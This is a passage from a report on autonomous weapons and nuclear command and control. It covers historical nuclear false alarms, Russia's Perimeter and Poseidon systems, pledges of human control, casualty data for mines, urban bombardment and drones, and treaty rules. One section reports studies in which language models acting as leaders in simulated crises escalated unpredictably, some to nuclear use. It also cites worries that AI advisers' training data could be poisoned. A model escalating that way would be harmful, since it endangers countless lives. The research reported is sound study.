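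In early 2023, CSIS ran a more rigorous set of games, described in its paper *Algorithmic Stability*. The games were a randomized trial that varied what players knew about how far a rival great power had adopted AI. The differences had no observable effect on strategy, and players generally combined diplomacy, economic pressure and other tools regardless of the rival's level of adoption. This result is reassuring about how people plan, but it is less informative about the patrol case, in which a weapon fires before anyone has chosen a strategy.

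A separate RAND study for the US Air Force found that a single technology usually enables a failure of deterrence without being its main cause. According to the study, the risk is greatest when several technologies together aggravate older sources of conflict. The value of *e* in the sum above therefore depends on the political situation and not only on the drone. For example, a mistaken attack might start a war during a blockade but lead only to an apology in a calm year.

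### Four nuclear false alarms

People keep close control over nuclear forces, and a person chooses the targets of a ballistic missile before launch. By the definitions used for other weapons, such a missile is semi-autonomous, like a HARM. A ranking based only on control would place the two together, even though the ballistic missile carries a nuclear warhead.

Scharre describes four false alarms that show what human control of nuclear weapons has depended on. He takes those of 1979, 1980 and 1995 from a list of 13 nuclear near-misses that the British institute Chatham House published in 2014.

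In November 1979, screens at NORAD, the command that watches for attacks on North America, showed a large Soviet missile attack. Somebody had left a training tape in the computer. Fighters took off and missile crews went on higher alert, but officers checked the early-warning radars, which showed no missiles.

In June 1980 a faulty computer chip caused another alarm at NORAD. Commanders told Zbigniew Brzezinski, President Carter's national security adviser, that 2,200 Soviet missiles were on their way. He was about to inform the president when NORAD realized that the alarm was false. (Some accounts place Brzezinski's call during the 1979 alarm.)

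On 26 September 1983, a computer system at a Soviet warning centre reported five American missiles to the duty officer, Lieutenant Colonel Stanislav Petrov (World Economic Forum, 2018). Soviet doctrine required him to report an attack to his superiors. He reported a malfunction instead, because the system was new and he reasoned that the United States would not start a nuclear war with only five missiles. Satellites had mistaken sunlight reflected from clouds for missile launches. Scharre cautions that nobody knows what headquarters would have done if Petrov had reported an attack.

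In January 1995 Norway launched a research rocket to study the northern lights. It resembled an American Trident missile launched from a submarine on Russian radar. A single missile made no sense as a full attack, but it could have been meant to blind Russian satellites with a high-altitude nuclear burst before the main attack. Officers brought the nuclear briefcase to President Yeltsin, who discussed a response with his commanders until they identified the rocket as harmless.

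These cases unevenly support the claim that human judgement beats software. In 1979 and 1980 people compared one source of information with another, and a program that required confirmation from radar could have rejected both alarms. Petrov's reasoning is harder to automate, because it rested on what an enemy would plausibly do. The Norwegian rocket is the hardest case, because the radar was working, the rocket was real, and a second sensor would have confirmed it.

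Unlike the Patriot crew in Kuwait, the people involved also had independent evidence or some other reason outside the machine itself to doubt its warning. They had minutes to decide, while the Patriot crew had about one minute. If new weapons or faster warning systems shorten that time, a person may remain formally in charge but be unable to question a warning as Petrov did.

Nor does a record without disaster prove that the danger was small. If each of the 13 incidents on the Chatham House list had carried a 5 per cent chance of a nuclear detonation, the chance of getting through all of them would still have been:

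$$(1 - 0.05)^{13} \approx 0.51$$

So a risk that almost anyone would call intolerable is compatible with what happened.

Human control is so useful with other weapons because a person can stop them after a first mistake. With nuclear weapons that chance nearly disappears, so nearly all the value of control lies in the minutes before launch. The United States cannot recall a ballistic missile it has launched or destroy it in flight. Stopping further launches would save lives, but the first warhead may already have killed more people than any conventional accident in history, and the other side may be about to retaliate.

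### Perimeter and Poseidon

Two Russian systems are often cited as exceptions to human control of nuclear weapons. Public knowledge of both is patchy.

Perimeter, which Western writers call the "Dead Hand", entered service in the Soviet Union in 1985. Its purpose was to guarantee retaliation if an American attack killed the leadership. The best-known description is in *The Dead Hand* (2009) by the journalist David Hoffman, who drew on people who had worked on Soviet nuclear forces. On his account it worked like this:

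1. In a crisis, the leadership switched the system on, which gave a small group of officers in a deep bunker advance permission to act.
2. The officers checked whether they had lost contact with the leadership and whether sensors had detected nuclear explosions on Soviet territory.
3. If all the conditions were met, they launched special command rockets.
4. These flew across the country and transmitted launch orders to the surviving nuclear missiles.

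Hoffman reports that Soviet planners considered a version without the officers and rejected it. If his account is right, Perimeter automated the transmission of an order but still required a human decision. In 2011 the commander of Russia's missile forces said the system still existed and was on duty. Russia has not published how the present version works, and public evidence does not show whether officers still make the final decision or how much the software now does.

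A serious argument for Perimeter is that assured retaliation lets leaders wait when a warning might be false. Without it, they have a reason to launch immediately, before they lose the ability to retaliate. Such a system might have made it easier to wait in 1983 or 1995. However, it also creates a new way to fail, because an accident or a conventional attack that cuts communications during a crisis would satisfy one of its conditions.

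Poseidon, earlier called Status-6, is a nuclear-powered torpedo designed to carry a nuclear warhead across an ocean. Russian television showed a drawing of it in 2015, apparently by accident, and President Putin presented it publicly in March 2018. In October 2025 he announced a successful test with its reactor running, which nobody outside Russia has confirmed. Estimates of its yield range from about 2 to 100 megatons, a roughly fourteenfold difference in blast area. The number Russia has ready for use is also unclear.

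Poseidon has to steer itself, so people often describe it as autonomous, but steering alone does not make it an autonomous weapon in the sense used for the Harpy. If a crew gives it a particular port to destroy, a person has chosen the target, and nothing public shows that it can choose another. The length of its journey sets it apart. At 130 kilometres an hour, within the range of speeds claimed for it, a voyage of 10,000 kilometres would take more than three days. Radio hardly penetrates seawater, so the crew might be unable to recall it if the war ended on the second day.

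### Promises to keep people in control

In its 2022 Nuclear Posture Review, the United States promised to keep a human "in the loop" for all actions critical to "informing and executing" a president's decision to use nuclear weapons. Britain and France joined it in a similar commitment that year. In December 2024 Congress put part of the principle into the annual defence act, which states as US policy that AI should not compromise nuclear safeguards, including the requirement for positive human action in carrying out a president's decision.

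That wording states a policy but does not impose a ban. A bill introduced in 2023 would have gone further by forbidding federal spending on any system that launches nuclear weapons without meaningful human control. In a March 2025 paper, the John Quincy Adams Society, an American foreign-policy group, still called for legislation to prohibit fully autonomous nuclear weapons. It considers a legal requirement for human oversight essential but insufficient, partly because of automation bias and shrinking decision times, and also proposes research on AI safety and joint arrangements for notifying other states of missile launches.

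On 16 November 2024, Presidents Biden and Xi met in Lima and affirmed the need to maintain human control over the decision to use nuclear weapons. This was the first such commitment China had made jointly with the United States. The statement is not legally binding, has no means of verification and does not include Russia.

In late 2025 the UN General Assembly adopted a non-binding resolution on the risks of AI in nuclear command, control and communications. More than 110 states supported it, but the United States and Russia voted against it. American policy already rejected automating launches, so the American vote does not imply that the United States wanted to automate them.

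A promise of human control over "the decision to use" nuclear weapons does not limit how much software may shape the information behind that decision. The American promise from 2022 is stronger because it also covers actions critical to informing the president. In 1979 and 1980, humans controlled every launch decision, and the danger came from what the computers displayed. Defense One's *Experts Say AI Could Raise the Risks of Nuclear War* (2018) reports that experts convened by RAND similarly worried that commanders might order strikes on the advice of AI assistants that had received wrong information. According to RAND, many of the experts feared that an enemy could cause this deliberately by hacking the system, manipulating its inputs or "poisoning" its training data.

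### Language models in simulated crises

Since 2024 researchers have tested how language models, the kind of AI behind chatbots, behave as advisers or leaders in invented crises.

Stanford's AI institute, HAI, summarizes an early experiment with five models. Eight fictional countries, each run by a copy of the same model, chose from a menu of actions, from negotiation to a full nuclear attack. Another model described the consequences, and the countries chose again. All five models showed some escalation that was hard to predict, and in a few runs a country used nuclear weapons. The model that escalated most was the only one that its developer had not trained with human feedback, which suggests that ordinary safety training has some effect.

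*Human vs. Machine* (2024) compared language models with 107 national security experts in a fictional crisis between the United States and China, in which an AI-enabled weapon set to fire automatically caused an accident. The experts and models showed considerable agreement on the general response but differed significantly on particular actions. When a model simulated a discussion among several advisers, the advisers hardly disagreed. Telling the model that the players were pacifists or aggressive sociopaths made no significant difference, which is a serious flaw if it is meant to stand in for real officials.

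Tests of more recent models have not settled the matter. In early 2026 Kenneth Payne of King's College London reported on 21 simulated nuclear crises between GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 3 Flash. At least one side used tactical nuclear weapons in about 95 per cent of the games, though all-out nuclear war was rare. GPT-5.2 was much more restrained in games with no fixed end than in games with a deadline.

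In a small game described in the National Security Institute's *Artificial Instinct* (2024), however, an AI acted more cautiously than a human team. Each played the US National Security Council in a crisis over Taiwan. The human team decided not to defend the outlying islands of Kinmen and Matsu by force, but it sent escorted ships through the Chinese blockade and told China it considered an attack on an American satellite an act of war. China invaded Taiwan in the game against the AI and backed down in the game against the human team.

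Each team played only one game, so that result could be chance. But it points to a problem with the other experiments, which judge a model largely by how aggressive its actions are. Sometimes firmness prevents a war or restraint leads to one, so a list of aggressive moves does not show which adviser makes war more likely.

There are better reasons not to treat these simulations as forecasts. Researchers give the model a list of actions, and it may choose a nuclear strike from that list more readily than an official would propose one. No lives are at stake, and a model may respond as though it were continuing a thriller. Changes in wording or deadlines can alter the outcome, and developers replace models within months. Governments have not said that they would let a language model decide on a launch. The simulations are more useful as a warning about taking advice from language models. If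 a model's recommendation depends on how an aide phrases the situation, an official with ten minutes to decide is unlikely to notice.

### Less destructive weapons may receive less care

Militaries take extraordinary precautions with nuclear weapons because everyone understands how destructive they are, but these precautions can fail. In 2007, an American B-52 bomber flew from North Dakota to Louisiana carrying six nuclear weapons without its crew's knowledge, and ground staff left the weapons unsecured until the next day.

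Scharre thinks the lower inherent hazard of autonomous weapons could make their risks harder to manage. Officers may regard a precise weapon with a modest warhead as safe and see no need for special procedures. Autonomous weapons would also spread to more armed forces than nuclear weapons have, including some with little interest in safety. He doubts that militaries that cannot always keep track of their nuclear weapons would reliably control large numbers of autonomous weapons.

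This is a prediction about how organizations behave, and Scharre offers no direct evidence that it has happened. The level of care should depend on where a weapon operates as well as on what it carries. Armies do not need nuclear-style safeguards for every small drone, and guarding thousands of them that way would be absurdly expensive. But the same drone that may need few precautions over a minefield in an existing war may need a senior officer's approval for every shot if it patrols beside a rival's fleet during a blockade.

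## What the casualty records of mines, city bombardment and small drones show

No dataset isolates the effect of human control from the effect of payload. To separate the two, researchers would need records of many attacks that differed only in the size of the charge, or only in whether a person chose the target. Casualty monitors instead count how many people each type of weapon killed or injured, and try to establish where it happened and who the victims were.

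Mines, the weapons used to bombard cities, and small drones are worth comparing because they combine control and payload differently. Anti-personnel mines have small charges, and nobody controls whom they harm. The bombs, missiles and shells that hit towns have much larger charges, and people usually aim them. Most short-range drones in Ukraine have small charges and a pilot who watches the target on video.

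### Mines

A factory-made anti-personnel mine typically contains between 30 and 250 grams of explosive, so the larger ones hold about as much as a hand grenade. A soldier decides where to put the mine but not whom it will hit, because it explodes when anyone steps on it or pulls its tripwire.

*Landmine Monitor*, the annual report of the International Campaign to Ban Landmines, recorded 6,929 casualties in 2025, the most since 2020 (Los Angeles Times, *Global land mine casualties hit a 5-year high*, 2026). Of these people, 1,955 died, 4,930 survived with injuries, and the fate of 44 is unknown (The Insider, *Число жертв мин достигло максимума в мире за пять лет*, 2026). Civilians made up 84 per cent of the casualties whose status was known. Children made up half of the civilians whose age was known (Arab News, *Children made up half of civilian mine casualties in 2025, report says*, 2026).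 The true total is probably higher, because many accidents go unreported.

These totals also include people hurt by unexploded shells and other remnants of war. Landmine Monitor (2025) recorded 6,279 casualties in 2024. Improvised mines caused 2,077 of them and factory-made anti-personnel mines 1,540, or 58 per cent between them. Improvised mines are an imperfect example of a small payload, since armed groups build them from whatever explosive they have, and some contain several kilograms.

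The most useful evidence in these records shows that mine casualties can rise while fighting declines. In Syria, they rose from 1,015 in 2024 to 1,602 in 2025, an increase equal to nine tenths of the net rise worldwide. Yet the United Nations' *Protection of civilians in armed conflict* (2026) lists Syria among the countries where civilian deaths from conflict fell markedly in 2025, because there was less fighting. Refugees were returning after the fall of the Assad government and farming land full of mines and unexploded ordnance.

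Human Rights Watch's *Landmines* (2026) links the 2025 total to new use, production and acquisition of mines. New use surely matters in Myanmar, where both sides in the civil war lay mines and the toll of 1,891 was the highest of any country, but it doesn't explain the jump in Syria.

A mine can explode only once, so a long life does not let it make more attacks. It does make it more likely that the single attack hits a civilian. Suppose a civilian has a 1 in 20,000 chance of setting off a particular mine on any given day. Over a battle that lasts a month, the chance is about 0.15 per cent. Over 20 years, or 7,300 days, it is:

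$$P = 1 - \left(1 - \frac{1}{20{,}000}\right)^{7{,}300} \approx 31\%$$

The charge is the same and nobody controls the mine in either case, but the risk is about 200 times higher. These figures are illustrative and assume that the mine keeps working and nobody removes it.

Removing mines can take decades. *Landmine Monitor* reports that 32 countries have current deadlines under the Mine Ban Treaty for clearing their land, and 26 of them have been working on it for 20 years or more. By contrast, a Harpy runs out of fuel within hours, even if nobody can call it back.

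The mine record is strong evidence that a small charge does not make an uncontrolled weapon safe, but an autonomous drone with the same charge would probably be less dangerous than a mine, because it would be a threat only for hours and would have a better sensor than a pressure plate. The danger also depends on the surroundings. In *Increasing autonomy in weapons systems*, a report for the campaign group Stop Killer Robots, Kayser (2021) notes that most early weapons with automated targeting operated at sea or in the air, where there are few other objects to confuse with a target. Mines were the exception, and they caused serious humanitarian problems. Many newer loitering munitions also attack targets on land, although manufacturers or news outlets report that an operator has to approve the strike.

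### Heavy weapons in towns

The British charity Action on Armed Violence (AOAV) counts casualties from explosive weapons by checking English-language news reports every day. In 2025 it recorded 49,814 deaths and injuries in 7,792 incidents, according to the main findings reproduced on the website Little Bunker (2026). Of these casualties, 45,362 (91 per cent) were civilians, and 97 per cent of the civilian casualties occurred in populated areas. Ara's *Fewer attacks but more deaths*, a newspaper report on the same data, puts civilian deaths at 17,589.

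The Explosive Weapons Monitor counted 22,600 civilian deaths in 2025, according to Humanity & Inclusion's *Explosive Weapons Killed More Than 22,600 Civilians in 2025, New Report Finds* (2026). That is 28 per cent more than AOAV's figure for the same year. The two use different sources. The Explosive Weapons Monitor's *Methodology* says its count draws on two existing databases, ACLED and Insecurity Insight, and misses some incidents.

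The United Nations recorded more than 37,000 civilian deaths in 20 conflicts in 2025. This figure covers all causes, from shootings to air strikes, and the UN presents it as a minimum. The UN calls explosive weapons in populated areas a leading cause of civilian harm but gives no separate total for them. It takes some of its evidence from AOAV, so its statement is only partly independent of AOAV's count.

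People aimed most of these weapons, often accurately. Gillen's *The Hierarchy of Explosive Violence*, which uses news reports from 2015 to 2024, attributes 50,866 of 112,399 deaths (45 per cent) to air strikes. She notes that attackers often used precision-guided munitions and still caused extensive civilian harm. Civilians may die in such a strike because the blast reaches beyond the target, because an officer picked the wrong building, or because the attacker wanted to kill them. Only the first is mainly a matter of payload, and the totals do not separate the three causes.

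AOAV's figure of 91 per cent is the civilian share of the casualties that reached the English-language press. AOAV recorded only about 4,450 non-civilian casualties worldwide in 2025, while Western governments put Russian military casualties in Ukraine alone at several hundred thousand. Reporters write about missiles that hit blocks of flats but seldom about shells that hit trenches. The mine figures have the same weakness, since the 275 casualties that *Landmine Monitor* lists in Ukraine for 2025 can't include more than a small part of the soldiers whom mines killed or wounded there.

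Monitors also miss injuries more often than deaths. In AOAV's data, 39 per cent of civilian casualties died, compared with about 17 per cent in the UN's figures for Ukraine, where UN staff investigate individual cases. Heavier bombing in places such as Gaza may account for some of the difference, but reporters who learn how many people died in a strike often don't learn how many went to hospital. It is therefore risky to compare how deadly two weapons are unless the same monitor counted the victims of both.

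The effect of payload is hard to isolate even within one war. In Ukraine, AOAV found that fewer attacks were causing more civilian harm in 2025. One of the worst was on Dnipro on 24 June, when Russian strikes killed 21 people and injured 314. Reader Supported News' *Ukrainian Civilian Casualties Rose by 26% in 2025, Researchers Say* (2026) quotes AOAV's possible explanations: more drone strikes, heavier munitions, deliberate choice of populated areas, and repeated strikes on urban infrastructure. Harm from heavier munitions would be an effect of payload, and harm from choosing populated areas would be an effect of intent, but AOAV does not estimate how much each contributed.

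Its director, Iain Overton, nevertheless told Ara that harm to civilians is inevitable and predictable when armies use certain weapons. He has a good case about bombs with a wide area of effect in crowded streets. But a commander can reduce the harm by choosing other targets for the same bombs, so the weapon alone does not determine the toll.

### Piloted drones in Ukraine

Short-range drones usually carry between a few hundred grams and a few kilograms of explosive. The UN's human rights monitoring mission in Ukraine found that these drones killed 577 civilians and injured 3,288 in 2025, 120 per cent more casualties than in 2024. They caused about a quarter of the civilian casualties the mission verified that year.

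The mission leaves out cases it cannot verify, so its totals are conservative. Novaya Gazeta Europe's *Analysts say 2025 was deadliest year of war* (2026) reports that Conflict Intelligence Team, a group of independent Russian analysts, recorded 13,952 injured civilians in unoccupied Ukraine alone. The UN figure for the whole country is just over 12,000.

Drone operators caused many of these casualties deliberately. In May 2025 the UN's Independent International Commission of Inquiry on Ukraine reported that Russian drone units had been systematically attacking civilians in and around the city of Kherson since July 2024, killing almost 150 people. Drones pursued people on foot, in cars and on buses, and hit ambulances. The commission interviewed residents and examined hundreds of videos, including footage from the drones' cameras, and concluded that the attacks amounted to the crime against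 humanity of murder. Russia denies that it targets civilians.

These pilots had more control over whom they hit than almost anyone else who uses explosive weapons. They could see the person they were about to attack, and could often turn the drone away until the last seconds. In the attacks that the commission described, this control did not protect civilians, because the pilots wanted to hit them.

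The small charges limited how many people each attack could hurt, but they also made it practical to hunt individuals. A drone is cheap enough to use against one cyclist, unlike a cruise missile. Its camera lets a pilot aim accurately enough to hurt someone with a charge that would be harmless a short distance away.

Human control still gives some protection against deliberate killing, because each attack takes up a pilot's time, some pilots may refuse, and their videos can become evidence against them and their commanders. An army that let software select people as targets would not need all those pilots, which is the danger Russell describes. But a rule that only requires a human operator would not have prevented the killings in Kherson.

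The United Nations reports that in 2025 drone attacks directly affected medical facilities, vehicles or staff in Colombia, Ethiopia, Sudan, Ukraine, Yemen, the Occupied Palestinian Territory and elsewhere. It does not say how many of the attacks were deliberate.

### Reported attacks by autonomous weapons

Navies and air-defence units have used supervised autonomous weapons in combat for decades, mostly against missiles. In January 2024, for example, the destroyer USS Gravely shot down a Houthi missile with its Phalanx, a radar-guided gun that can detect and fire at threats automatically. Such weapons have also hit friendly forces. During the 1991 Gulf War, a Phalanx on the frigate USS Jarrett fired at a cloud of chaff, the metallic strips that ships release to confuse enemy radar, and a few rounds struck the battleship USS Missouri. The gun fires solid, non-explosive rounds, and the damage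 was minor.

It is much harder to confirm that an autonomous weapon has attacked people or vehicles on land. The best-known claim concerns the Turkish Kargu-2 drones that Russell mentions. In March 2021 the UN Panel of Experts on Libya published an account of the 2020 retreat of General Khalifa Haftar's forces from the area around Tripoli. According to the panel, either drones or lethal autonomous weapons such as the Kargu-2 hunted down the retreating convoys. The panel added that the autonomous weapons had been programmed to attack without a data connection to an operator, and called this a true "fire, forget and find" capability.

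The panel's job was to investigate violations of the arms embargo on Libya. It has good evidence that the Kargu-2 had reached the country, but much weaker evidence about target selection. The word "or" makes it unclear which weapons attacked the convoys. The panel describes what the Kargu-2 could do but gives no evidence of which mode it was in during any particular attack, and attributes no specific death to the drone. The chief executive of STM, the manufacturer, told the newspaper Nikkei in 2021 that the drone could not select and attack a target unless an operator pressed a button.

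Manufacturers' statements don't settle such questions either. Kayser notes that some companies advertise autonomy because it sounds innovative, while others stress human decisions because they know the subject is controversial. The Israeli firm IAI has done both with its Mini Harpy, a loitering munition that can fly for two hours and carries an 8-kilogram warhead. IAI says an operator can stop an attack until the last moment, but it also offers a "fully autonomous" option. An investigator who finds the wreckage of such a weapon can identify the model and perhaps the warhead, but may be unable to tell which mode the crew had selected.

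Later claims from Ukraine have similar gaps. In October 2023 *New Scientist* reported, largely on evidence from the manufacturer, that Ukraine's Saker Scout drones had attacked Russian forces without human oversight on a small scale. In June 2025 Ukraine's military intelligence agency said that the Russian V2U, the attack drone with coloured wings described earlier, could find and select targets by itself. The agency had examined captured drones and found a small computer powerful enough to run image-recognition software. This finding supports the claim about the drone's abilities but does not establish that a V2U chose the target in any particular strike. The agency is also part of one side's armed forces.

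Ukraine's security service said that some of the drones in its June 2025 raid on Russian air bases lost their signal and continued under AI guidance. But planners had designated the targets beforehand, so people still decided what to attack, as with Swarmer's bombers.

Claims about 2026 include few details. CNA's *Nations at UN talks on AI killer robots agree to more talks* (2026) reported in November that, according to activists, drones able to strike targets independently had been used in a few conflict zones, though not widely. The article does not identify a weapon, a place or a victim. It quotes Tegmark as saying that autonomous weapons "enable atrocities". The drone atrocities that the commission documented in Kherson were committed with piloted drones.

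No known public investigation has confirmed that a drone killed someone after selecting its own target. This is weak evidence that such weapons are safe, because armies may have used very few of them, the drone usually destroys itself in the attack, and the force that launched it has little reason to publish its software logs.

### Why the totals do not rank the weapons

The table sets the cases side by side. Harm means recorded casualties, both dead and injured.

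| Case | Payload | Control over the target | Duration of the threat | Intent | Harm |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mines and explosive remnants, 2025 | Often under 250 g; improvised mines can hold several kg | None once in place | Years or decades | Usually to block enemy movement | 6,929 people |
| Explosive weapons, mainly in towns, 2025 | Often from several kg to hundreds of kg | A person usually aims | Seconds, if they explode as intended | From lawful attacks to deliberate killing | 45,362 civilians |
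| Short-range drones in Ukraine, 2025 | A few hundred grams to a few kg | Usually a pilot | One flight | Includes deliberate attacks on civilians | 3,865 civilians |
| Kargu-2 in Libya, 2020 | About 1.4 kg | Disputed | One flight of about half an hour | To attack retreating fighters | None confirmed |
| V2U in Ukraine, 2025 | A few kg | Reportedly autonomous | One flight | Unclear | None confirmed |

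The explosive weapons in the second row hurt nearly twelve times as many civilians as the short-range drones, but this ratio doesn't measure how much payload matters. The second row covers the whole world, while the drone figure covers one country. Some victims also appear in more than one row, because AOAV's data include improvised devices and small drones.

The number of weapons used is an even bigger problem, because nobody outside the armies knows it. If Russian and Ukrainian forces together flew two million short-range drones in 2025, which is only a guess, there was about one recorded civilian casualty for every 500 drones. The missile attack on Dnipro hurt 335 people in one day. This comparison doesn't isolate the effect of payload, because most of the drones were aimed at soldiers near the front, while the missiles came down in a large city. The difference in population density could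 produce much of the gap even if the warheads were the same size.

Changes from year to year have the same limitation. The Explosive Weapons Monitor's count of civilian deaths fell by 21 per cent between 2024 and 2025, and Humanity & Inclusion attributes almost all of the fall to ceasefires in Gaza and Lebanon. Armies brought the total down by dropping fewer bombs, without needing smaller bombs or better supervision.

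AOAV also includes only incidents in which news reports mention at least one casualty, so its average of 6.4 casualties per incident (49,814 casualties in 7,792 incidents) is too high for attacks in general. The error could be larger for small weapons, which are more likely to miss everyone, and for weapons that the press seldom covers.

The American Claymore mine could in principle allow a fairer comparison. It fires steel balls at whoever is in front of it, and a soldier can either set it off by hand after seeing who is there or attach a tripwire and leave. The charge is the same either way, so comparing casualties per mine used with each type of trigger would come close to measuring the value of human control. *Landmine Monitor* cannot supply these figures, because it counts casualties from mines that victims set off and leaves out those from mines that a person detonates by remote control.

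## How arms-control treaties have used payload and human control as legal tests

The 1997 Mine Ban Treaty distinguishes weapons by how they are set off, which the casualty records do not. Under the treaty, a soldier may fire a Claymore by hand but not with a tripwire, regardless of how much explosive it contains. Other agreements regulate weapons by weight, no matter who or what sets them off. The 2008 Convention on Cluster Munitions uses both tests.

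### Limits based on payload

The earliest payload limit was a minimum weight, set when governments meeting in St Petersburg in 1868 agreed not to use explosive or incendiary projectiles lighter than 400 grams in wars among themselves. According to *St Petersburg Declaration relating to Explosive Projectiles, 1868*, a page in the Swedish legal database lagen.nu, the Russian military had invented a bullet in 1863 that exploded on hitting something hard. It was meant mainly for blowing up ammunition wagons. In 1867 the military modified the bullet to explode on soft surfaces too, and Russia then invited the other governments to discuss a ban.

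According to the preamble, reproduced in the ICRC's *Declaration Renouncing the Use, in Time of War, of Explosive Projectiles*, the only legitimate aim in war is to weaken the enemy's forces, and disabling soldiers is enough to achieve it. An ordinary bullet already disables the soldier it hits, so making it explode only adds to his suffering. An artillery shell can disable several soldiers at once, so its explosive has a military purpose. The 400-gram limit roughly separated bullets from the lightest shells of the time.

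Armies no longer observe the 400-gram minimum literally, and many aircraft cannon and grenade launchers fire explosive rounds that weigh less. The reason for the limit has lasted better, and the ICRC's 2005 study of customary law describes a narrower rule against using bullets that explode inside the human body as anti-personnel weapons.

The 1868 limit may not be an adequate substitute for the minimum payload that Tegmark's guests discussed in Boston. A drone with a three-gram charge might weigh far less than 400 grams, but a lawyer could argue that it is not a "projectile".

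The Missile Technology Control Regime, which the G7 countries founded in 1987, is an informal arrangement to restrict exports and does not ban any weapon. It now has 35 member states. Its strictest category covers missiles and drones that can carry at least 500 kilograms at least 300 kilometres, and members agree to refuse nearly all such exports.

The founders chose 500 kilograms as the approximate weight of a simple nuclear warhead, and 300 kilometres as a distance that would matter even in a small region. They used weight as a stand-in for destructive power. A bomb like the one dropped on Hiroshima would release 30,000 times as much energy as 500 kilograms of TNT. "Payload" here means everything the missile carries that it does not need for flight, including the warhead's casing.

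Because a missile can usually fly further with a lighter load, members have to consider range and payload together. A missile sold with a 1,000-kilogram warhead and a range of 250 kilometres may belong in the strictest category if it could carry 500 kilograms past 300 kilometres.

The type of human control does not affect how a drone is classified. The American MQ-9 Reaper meets the threshold because it can carry well over 500 kilograms and fly far more than 300 kilometres, even though a pilot steers it remotely. The Harpy, which finds its own targets, carries about 32 kilograms and falls into a less strict category because of its range. In 2020 the United States announced that it would treat drones slower than 800 kilometres an hour more leniently. This made the Reaper easier to sell, and the decision had nothing to do with the drone's autonomy.

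In Dublin in 2022, more than 80 states endorsed a political declaration on explosive weapons in populated areas. They promised to restrict or refrain from using such weapons, "as appropriate", where harm to civilians can be expected. The declaration has no numerical limit and is not legally binding, and Russia, China and Israel did not join.

A numerical limit on payload would be easier to enforce but would reflect the danger poorly, because the harm also depends on the weapon's accuracy and on who is nearby. Without one, however, the commander who wants to use the weapon also estimates the expected harm. An outsider who disputes the estimate needs to know what the commander knew, which is much harder to find out than the weight of a bomb.

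### Limits on weapons that nobody controls

A treaty signed at The Hague in 1907 contains an early legal test of control. During the Russo-Japanese War of 1904–05, sea mines had drifted into shipping lanes and killed Chinese fishermen and sailors, whose country was neutral. The treaty laid down three rules:

- A drifting contact mine must become harmless within an hour after the person who laid it "ceases to control" it.
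- An anchored contact mine must become harmless as soon as it breaks loose.
- A torpedo must become harmless if it misses.

These rules limit how long a weapon stays dangerous once its user can no longer influence it, which reduces *t* in the damage-potential model. In a current of two kilometres an hour, a compliant drifting mine travels about two kilometres before it becomes safe. None of the rules requires a person to approve an explosion.

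The treaty covers only mines that explode on contact. It did not cover Germany's magnetic mines of the Second World War or the American CAPTOR mine, which detected submarines by sound. A rule limited to one kind of trigger can become outdated when engineers invent another.

In 1996 CCW states amended the convention's mines protocol and added figures for reliability. Anti-personnel mines that aircraft or artillery scatter from a distance have to meet two standards:

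1. No more than 10 per cent may fail to destroy themselves within 30 days.
2. Each mine also needs a backup that deactivates it, usually because its battery runs out. After 120 days, no more than 1 in 1,000 may still work.

In the previous section's illustration, a civilian had a 1 in 20,000 chance of setting off a given mine on any day. At that rate, 10,000 mines that last 20 years hurt about 3,060 civilians. If the mines only just meet the protocol's standards, they hurt about 15 civilians in the first 30 days, four or five in the next 90, and three over the remaining years, a total of about 22.

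These are design standards, and mines may perform worse in the field. American forces scattered about 118,000 self-destructing mines in the 1991 Gulf War, and the Pentagon's reliability figures implied that about a dozen would fail. In 2002 the US General Accounting Office reported that a clearance company had found nearly 2,000 failed mines in one of Kuwait's seven sectors.

Under the protocol, human supervision can replace these built-in mechanisms. Soldiers may lay anti-personnel mines by hand without them if they fence and mark the area and watch it to keep civilians out. For a Claymore with a tripwire, the protocol waives the fence for up to 72 hours if the unit that placed it stays close by and keeps civilians away.

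The Mine Ban Treaty, concluded a year later, is much stricter. It bans any mine designed to explode because of the "presence, proximity or contact of a person". The ban includes mines that self-destruct, because a mine set to destroy itself after thirty days is just as dangerous to a child who steps on it on the second day.

Payload makes no difference under the treaty either. The treaty does not cover anti-vehicle mines (Delval and Rogers 2025, *Legality and Reality*), even though many contain several kilograms of explosive, dozens of times more than a typical anti-personnel mine. Negotiators accepted this because an anti-vehicle mine normally needs far more pressure than a person's weight to set it off. It still endangers anyone in a bus or on a tractor, and nobody controls which vehicle sets it off.

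### The cluster-munition exclusion

A cluster munition is a shell, rocket or bomb that opens in the air and scatters smaller explosives, called submunitions. Under the Convention on Cluster Munitions, each submunition weighs less than 20 kilograms. Negotiators objected that submunitions hit everything across a wide area and that those that fail to explode remain on the ground like mines.

Article 2(2)(c) excludes weapons designed to avoid both effects. They must meet all five of these conditions:

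1. **The munition contains fewer than ten submunitions.** This limits both the number of attacks and the number of duds. An American M26 rocket scatters 644 submunitions, so a 10 per cent failure rate leaves about 64 on the ground. With nine submunitions, the same rate leaves one on average.
2. **Each submunition weighs more than four kilograms.** This rules out the small bomblets that caused most of the trouble, and leaves room for sensors and electronics. It is a minimum weight, so it allows each explosion to be larger.
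3. **Each is designed to detect and attack a single target object.** A submunition that explodes wherever it happens to land does not qualify.
4. **Each has an electronic self-destruction mechanism.** It destroys the submunition if the main fuze does not set it off.
5. **Each also has an electronic self-deactivating feature.** If self-destruction fails too, the submunition stops working when an essential component, such as its battery, runs out.

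The negotiators had a recent reason not to rely on self-destruction alone. Israel had used M85 bomblets with self-destruct fuzes in Lebanon in 2006. Supporters of the bomblets claimed that about 1 per cent would fail, but a 2007 study by Norwegian People's Aid and other researchers found that about 10 per cent had failed in the field.

The exclusion permits weapons such as the Swedish-French BONUS artillery shell. Gunners fire it at an area where they expect armoured vehicles. The shell releases two submunitions, which spin as they fall and scan the ground with infrared and laser sensors. If a submunition detects an object that matches its criteria, it fires a metal slug into the top of the object. If it finds nothing, it destroys itself. The German SMArt 155 works in a similar way.

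The table compares the BONUS with the M26 and the CBU-105, whose 40 skeets also find their own targets.

| Condition | BONUS | CBU-105 | M26 rocket |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fewer than ten submunitions | Yes: 2 | No: 40 skeets | No: 644 |
| More than 4 kg each | Yes: about 6.5 kg | No: about 3.4 kg | No: about 0.2 kg |
| Detects a single target | Yes | Yes | No |
| Self-destruction and self-deactivation | Yes | Yes, by design | No |
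| Result | Allowed | Banned | Banned |

A BONUS submunition without its target-finding sensors would be illegal under the Convention on Cluster Munitions. The gunners choose the area and the group of vehicles to attack, as an aircrew does with the CBU-105, and the sensors select the individual vehicle. The convention therefore requires a machine to make a choice that many critics of autonomous weapons want to reserve for people, and it does not require a person to approve the individual target.

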